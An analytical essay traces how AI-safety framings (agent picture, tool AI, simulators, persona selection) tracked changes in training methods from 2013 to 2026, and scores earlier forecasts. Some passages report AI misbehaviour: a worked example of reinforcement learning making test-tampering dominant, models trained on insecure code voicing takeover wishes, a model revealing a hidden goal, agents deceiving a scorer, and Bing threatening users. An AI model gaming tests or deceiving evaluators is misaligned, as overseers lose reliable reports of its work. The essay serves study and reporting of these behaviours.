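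Even people who shared the same institutions disagreed more than one might expect. *Big Picture AI Safety (2024)* reports interviews with 17 experts, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024, who were asked to give their own views rather than defer to others. Many expected the main threat to be a takeover by misaligned AI, but more of them disputed this than the interviewer had anticipated. Funders and reading lists had made the picture of AI as an agent the usual starting point, but not everyone who started there was persuaded by it.

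## Did the framings follow the AI technology of their time?

Money and forums can spread a framing, but researchers also consider the AI systems of their time. If they mostly adopt the framing that fits those systems, a framing should gain followers when systems that fit it appear and lose them when different ones take over. Developers have changed how they train their leading systems twice since 2013, so this prediction can be tested.

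| Period | Main training method | Best-known systems | Framings they resembled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2019 | Reinforcement learning in games | AlphaGo and other game-playing programs | Agent picture |
| 2020–2023 | Predicting text | GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4 | Tool AI, oracle AI, CAIS, simulators |
| 2024–2026 | Predicting text, then reinforcement learning on long tasks | Assistants that write software and use other programs | Agent picture, ecosystem view |

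The periods overlap. OpenAI published GPT-2 in 2019, for example, and used some reinforcement learning to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT.

The agent picture is older than the first period. Omohundro and Bostrom had set out its main arguments by 2012, a year before DeepMind presented a program that learned Atari games from the screen and the score. Game-playing programs made the agent picture easier to believe, because they chose actions that raised a number, but they didn't inspire it. AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in March 2016, and later that year Karnofsky gave reinforcement learning as one reason for doubting tool AI.

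Other evidence from this period fits less well. Most of the safety researchers surveyed in 2020 had become less worried about a single superintelligence since entering the field, even though game-playing agents had been in the news for years. In the same decade's AI, Drexler saw translation systems and image classifiers that each did one job. The technology could support more than one framing, depending on which systems a researcher considered typical.

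### The simulator framing

In September 2022 janus argued that GPT-3 fitted none of the categories researchers had been debating. An agent has a goal, but GPT-3 would continue a speech for either side of an argument. An oracle tries to give true answers, but GPT-3 produces likely continuations of text, so it may follow one false rumour with another. A tool is built for a particular task, but GPT-3 could do many tasks that nobody had trained it for.

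The essay proposed a new category, the simulator. A language model produces text by repeating three steps:

1. The model reads the text so far and gives every possible next word a probability, written P(next word | text so far).
2. A simple program picks one word at random, favouring the more probable ones.
3. The program adds that word to the text, and the model reads the longer text.

If a language model is given the start of a story about a smuggler, it may work out whom to bribe and how to cross a border. The smuggler has a goal, but the model could just as easily continue the story with an arrest.

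janus compared the model to the laws of physics. Those laws govern every student who sits an exam, yet nobody concludes from a wrong answer that physics has failed the exam. In the same way, it makes little sense to ask whether GPT-3 is honest or wants power. The question applies to a character, which janus called a simulacrum, and the next character may be different.

This distinction meant that Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis applied to fewer systems. An AI that wanted to predict text accurately would have reason to make the world's text easier to predict, to improve itself and to prevent anyone from switching it off. janus saw no reason to expect this of GPT-3, because developers had trained it on existing text, so nothing it predicted during training could change what it had to predict next. The counterfactual oracle was supposed to remove the incentive to manipulate people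 by rewarding only answers that nobody read. Ordinary text prediction came close to meeting that condition, though nobody had designed it to.

The condition doesn't hold perfectly. People copy a chatbot's explanations into articles, and developers train the next model on those articles, so a model's output can affect what later models learn. A model without goals of its own can also imitate a character with dangerous ones. janus adapted Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to argue that a model trained to predict can imitate agents with any goal.

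### Role play

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) developed the idea as it applies to chatbots, and *Nature* later published a version of the paper. A company turns a language model into a chatbot partly by starting the conversation with a hidden introduction that describes a helpful assistant and gives samples of how it talks. The model then continues the script.

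Shanahan and colleagues thought a chatbot was more like an improviser who keeps many parts open than an actor who learns one part in advance, and illustrated the difference with a guessing game. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object, then tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. The chatbot doesn't choose an object at the start. It gives consistent answers, each of which rules out some objects. If the person gives up and asks what the object was, the chatbot names one that fits its answers. If the person regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits.

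Characters work the same way, which helps explain the strange conversations people had with Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February 2023, when it threatened some users and declared its love for others. Suppose that after the hidden introduction a model gives 99% weight to a polite assistant and 1% to a resentful machine from science fiction. The resentful machine would make a threat in half of such conversations, and the assistant in one out of a thousand. If a threat does appear, the weight of the resentful machine rises to

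0.01 × 0.5 / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 83%

and the model will probably go on in that character. On this account, the threats did not reveal a true personality behind the polite one. Shanahan and colleagues thought there wasn't one, and that a chatbot was "role-play all the way down".

They were describing models before reinforcement learning, and they saw that this reassurance had a limit. They noted that once a chatbot can send email or use websites, the difference between acting for itself and playing a character that does "starts to look a little moot", since a person whose bank account it empties loses the same amount either way.

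### Why the idea spread

The simulator essay appeared almost three months before ChatGPT introduced millions of people to a system that the older categories described badly. LessWrong users later nominated 339 posts from 2022 for the site's annual review. *The LessWrong 2022 Review* (RobertM, 2023) listed "Simulators" third by votes after the first round. The two posts above it, "AGI Ruin" and "Death With Dignity", were pessimistic statements from MIRI, the agent picture's home institution, so the new framing became popular without displacing the old one.

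"Simulators" succeeded despite being hard to read. One admirer tried sending the essay to friends, found it too dense and roundabout for them, and wrote a simpler version. Drexler's CAIS report was also hard to read, and its readers had to imagine a future economy of services. Readers of "Simulators" could instead open a language model and watch a character change when they altered its instructions.

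The essay also suggested work that researchers could start immediately. They could study which opening text produced which character, and several proposed using such text to get safe and useful research out of models. janus had written the essay at Conjecture, an AI safety company, so it had some institutional support, though far less than the Future of Humanity Institute had given Drexler and Bostrom.

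Yudkowsky objected that language models are predictors, not imitators, and that the difference matters. Predicting a text perfectly can require abilities that its writer never had. A LessWrong reviewer illustrated this with a hash, a short code that a computer can easily calculate from a text but can hardly ever turn back into it. If a web page prints the hash before the text, a model reading from the top would have to reverse the hash to predict the text, while the person who wrote the page started with the text.

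The reviewer had met people who wrongly concluded from the essay that language models could never surpass humans, or that larger models would only imitate more faithfully and so add no danger. Defenders of the essay replied that it compared a simulation with the text as it develops word by word, and made almost no claim about what happens inside the network. This reply answers the hash example, but it also reduces how much the framing can predict. If the network may solve problems in any way at all, calling it a simulator doesn't help predict how capable or dangerous its characters can become.

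### When developers trained models to act

Yann LeCun once compared AI training to a cake in which learning by prediction was most of the cake and reinforcement learning was the cherry on top. By 2024, developers were adding far more reinforcement learning, and in 2026 one forum writer thought reinforcement learning might have reached the same scale as prediction.

The two methods reward different things. In text prediction, a model reads text that someone else wrote and receives a penalty of −log P(actual next word), which is small when the model gave that word a high probability. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the text itself, including any commands to other programs, and developers reward it according to the result.

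Suppose a model has to make a program pass its tests. Among the human programmers it has learned from, 98% repair the program and 2% quietly change the tests. A model trained only to predict what they would do will cheat in about 2% of its attempts. Reinforcement learning can make this human habit much more common if cheating succeeds more often. Suppose repairing the program works 40% of the time and changing the tests works 90% of the time. Each round of training multiplies the probability of each method by its success rate, then rescales the two probabilities to add up to 100%. The model then cheats 4% of the time after one round, 54% after five rounds, and 99% after ten.

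janus's reassurance no longer has its original basis, because developers now train models by judging the consequences of the text the models produce. janus's essay covered only models trained by prediction and left the effect of further training as an open question, so the new method means the framing applies to fewer models, but does not refute it.

People who liked the simulator framing disagreed about whether it still applied after further training. Some thought that further training only made certain characters more likely, and that the underlying model remained a simulator. Others expected that enough reinforcement learning would combine pieces of many characters into one agent, or strengthen a single character until it displaced the rest. A third group doubted that the distinction was still useful, because an outside observer could not easily tell an agent from a simulator that always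 plays the same agent.

### What the research on personas kept

Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, offered a revised version in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) and credited the idea to janus, Shanahan and others. In their account, a model first learns to imitate many characters. Developers then train it on conversations in which one of these characters, the Assistant, answers users. Each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like, and the model adjusts the character to fit.

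This explains why a model that researchers trained to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests then expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. The code had nothing to do with world domination, but someone who secretly puts security holes in a customer's program is more likely to be malicious in other ways too. When the researchers changed the requests so that users explicitly asked for insecure code, the model wrote much the same code without becoming malicious in general, because writing it was now evidence of an assistant that follows instructions.

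One team also found an internal pattern in a version of GPT-4o that strongly controlled this kind of malicious behavior. The same pattern was active when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters, so the extra training had apparently drawn on a type of character the model had already learned.

The agent picture may have supplied some of those characters. Marks and colleagues gave a Claude model the beginning of a private thought about hiding its secret goal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips". This goal is Bostrom's old example and a standard plot in stories about AI, and they thought it extremely implausible that training had rewarded it. A framing can influence the technology as well as follow it. In an experiment by Tice and colleagues, which Marks and colleagues cited, adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the training text made the finished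 assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better.

Marks and colleagues left open whether all of a model's goals belong to the characters it plays. At one extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. At the other, it is like a masked monster that plays the Assistant to serve its own goals. In between, the model has a simple router that selects which character to play. For example, if developers rewarded a model for keeping users talking, it might learn to switch characters whenever a user lost interest. The system as a whole would then pursue attention, although none of its characters did.

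A coin-flip experiment is a problem for the simplest version of the simulator framing. Researchers wrote a message in which a user promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 an easy probability question if a coin landed heads, and a request to help poison a city's water supply if it landed tails. They cut the message off just before the result and had the model complete the user's sentence. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the original text predictor gave each outcome about 50%. A neutral simulator should predict a fair coin, but here the Assistant's preferences had affected the user's words.

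Marks and colleagues expected that much more reinforcement learning would give models more chances to develop goals outside any character. Such training grew substantially during 2025, and they had not noticed their account becoming less accurate, though they described this as an intuitive judgement. It is also hard to think of a result that would prove the account wrong. The OpenAI agents that tried to fool a scorer in July 2026 may have been pursuing reward, but the training text also includes students who cheat in exams, so the agents could also have been acting like such a character.

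### Agents on sale

By late 2026, agents had become ordinary consumer products. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had opened its agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. A Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Mark Zuckerberg said more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Meta's rival agent in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, October 2026).

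Some of what these products do still resembles Karnofsky's tool. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a television its user bought now costs $300 less, checks whether the shop will match the price, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The user makes the final decision, but the Dot looked for the lower price without being asked. In another, a Dot helps launch a small business and keeps looking for customers as it grows. That task has no natural end, unlike the bounded services Drexler described.

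The time horizon is the usual measure of how much models can do unaided. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% version as the task length at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. Length here means the time a human expert needs for the task, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model runs for two hours.

| When | 50% time horizon | Reported by |
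|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | about 110 minutes | *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) |
| January 2026 | about 5 hours | Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* |
| March 2026 | about 12 hours | Cotra |
| November 2026 | about a work week | Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* |

Cotra estimated that the horizon had previously doubled a little under twice a year, which would imply a horizon of roughly ten minutes when GPT-4 came out in March 2023. That is long enough to write an email or fix a small bug, but not to run a project, so "tool" was a fair description of the chatbots of 2023.

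*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, covered longer tasks and tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America summarised the results in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. The new agents are strongest where developers can reward them most easily, as one would expect if the training method shaped them.

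### Scoring the forecasts

In April 2023 a LessWrong user tried to decide who had won the argument about tool AI. The post compared Karnofsky's claim that a tool should be the default picture of AGI with two replies. Yudkowsky had answered that tool AI was far from trivial and was not obviously how people would or should build AGI. Gwern had made the stronger claim that tools would be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than agents. Chatbots that mostly gave advice were evidence against Gwern's claim but hardly affected Yudkowsky's.

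The user thought Karnofsky deserved credit but that Gwern was winning. A participant on the Effective Altruism Forum thought both sides were fairly wrong, because single systems had turned out more general than supporters of tool AI expected, yet were "extremely non-agentic". Another disagreed, but would admit to having been very wrong if the best systems in five years were still basically autocomplete, unable to take long series of actions without people or to keep learning as they worked. This test would count only if nobody had deliberately slowed the development of agents. By late 2026 models could complete long series of actions, so the participant was right on the first part of the test.

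A third exchange concerned a story used by Nate Soares of MIRI, in which an enchanted broom floods a room because its only goal is a full cauldron. One LessWrong commenter doubted that a robot running a language model would do this. The commenter argued that ChatGPT understood ordinary requests quite well, and that if the story were right, GPT-4 should already have been taking instructions absurdly literally. Another replied that such a model might still find deception in its training text and act on it. Both had a point, since the agents of 2026 seldom misunderstand what people want, but OpenAI's test agents still spent days trying to deceive a scorer.

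Longer forecasts are easier to judge claim by claim. Gwern's essay was online by 2017 and Drexler's report came out in 2019, so their entries for 2016 show how the claims would have looked that year.

| Forecast | 2016 | 2023 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Karnofsky:** the first AGI will advise people, who decide whether to act | Doubtful. The most famous systems were game-playing agents | Doing well. Chatbots answered and people acted | Doing badly. Companies sell general assistants that act |
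| **Karnofsky:** people will be able to see how it reached its advice | Doubtful. Deep learning was hard to interpret | Wrong | Mostly wrong, though researchers can identify some internal traits |
| **Gwern:** competition will turn tools into agents | Little evidence | Early signs. Developers were connecting chatbots to other software | Right for leading products |
| **Gwern:** choosing actions makes a system more intelligent | Doing well. AlphaGo improved by playing itself | Doing badly. GPT-4 learned mainly from fixed text | Partly right. Reinforcement learning improved programming and mathematics, but started from text predictors |
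| **Drexler:** general ability will come from many specialised systems | Plausible. Most systems did one job | Wrong. One model did many jobs | Mostly wrong |
| **Drexler:** superintelligent services will come before AGI agents | Plausible | Right so far | Unclear. The agents on sale aren't the self-modifying kind he meant |
| **Drexler:** progress will come from automating AI research | Little evidence | Early signs. Models produced training data for other models | Doing well. A METR study found that AI may have doubled the speed of progress at Anthropic |

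Newsroom America reported the METR study in the last row, which METR published in heavily redacted form.

The standing of Karnofsky's first forecast has reversed twice, and whether it was right depends on how AGI is defined. Somebody who thinks GPT-4 was already AGI could say that the first AGI did advise people and that agents came later. He would be wrong according to anyone who thinks AGI arrived in 2026 or hasn't arrived yet. Only Gwern's claim about competition and Drexler's about automating AI research looked better at every date. Neither depends on which training method wins, which may be why changes of method weakened them so little.

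### Where the pattern breaks

A framing could fit the technology of its time and still fail to gain traction. In 2023, Drexler wrote that people seemed to be living in "an AI-services world", but no large research programme formed around CAIS, his 2019 model, and he gave most of his own new attention to open agencies. Millions of people were also using something that looked like an oracle, but this brought little new work on Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs.

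Proposals can even gain support when technology moves away from them. In 2025, companies were already racing to build agents. Bengio founded LawZero and Aguirre published his case for tool AI that year, both reacting against this trend.

Opinion among leaders of the field didn't simply follow the technology either. Those who attended the Summit on Existential Security in February 2026 slightly favored doing less work on takeover by misaligned AI, although AI agents had been improving quickly for two years.

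### Did people overreact?

How far a new system should change somebody's mind depends on how surprising it would be under each forecast. Suppose a researcher in 2022 thinks it equally likely that advanced AI will consist mainly of tools or mainly of agents. Then ChatGPT appears. A successful chatbot has a 90% chance of appearing in 2023 if tools are the future, and a 60% chance if agents are, since companies might well build a chatbot first and add actions later. The researcher should now put the probability of tools at

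0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 60%

which is a small change. By late 2026 millions of people use agents. If that had a 10% chance of happening in a world of tools and a 95% chance in a world of agents, the probability of tools falls from 60% to about 14%. The numbers are invented, but they show why the second observation says more. Both forecasts allowed for chatbots, while only one expected mass-market agents so soon.

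By this standard, some people did overreact to chatbots. janus wrote in 2022 that recent progress had weakened two of the reasons for studying agents: that reinforcement learning seemed to be the way to reach AGI, and that agents would be useful enough for people to build them. Within about two years, developers were relying on reinforcement learning again, and companies were building agents because customers wanted them. janus also wrote that the third reason, the theoretical danger of agents, "remains compelling", so readers who took the essay as proof that AI would stay harmless were less justified than janus.

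Researchers still learned from text predictors that a machine can become broadly capable without pursuing goals, and the agents built since then don't disprove it. The forum participant who called both sides wrong had expected otherwise.

Cotra's experience suggests that people can also react too little. In January 2026 she predicted that the best model would have a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By March, a new model had reached an estimated 12 hours, and she wrote that her forecasts for software already seemed much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain (the range was 5.3 to 66 hours), so she might have been reacting to noise. November's figure of about a work week, or 40 hours, was near the top of her original range.

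Task length can be a misleading measure of AI progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking a person half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than those taking two minutes. Progressing from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30 minutes to five hours. Both are tenfold increases, so task length alone overstates the first advance relative to the second. Much of the first advance probably came in the chatbot years, and the second mostly in 2025, when models were learning to act.
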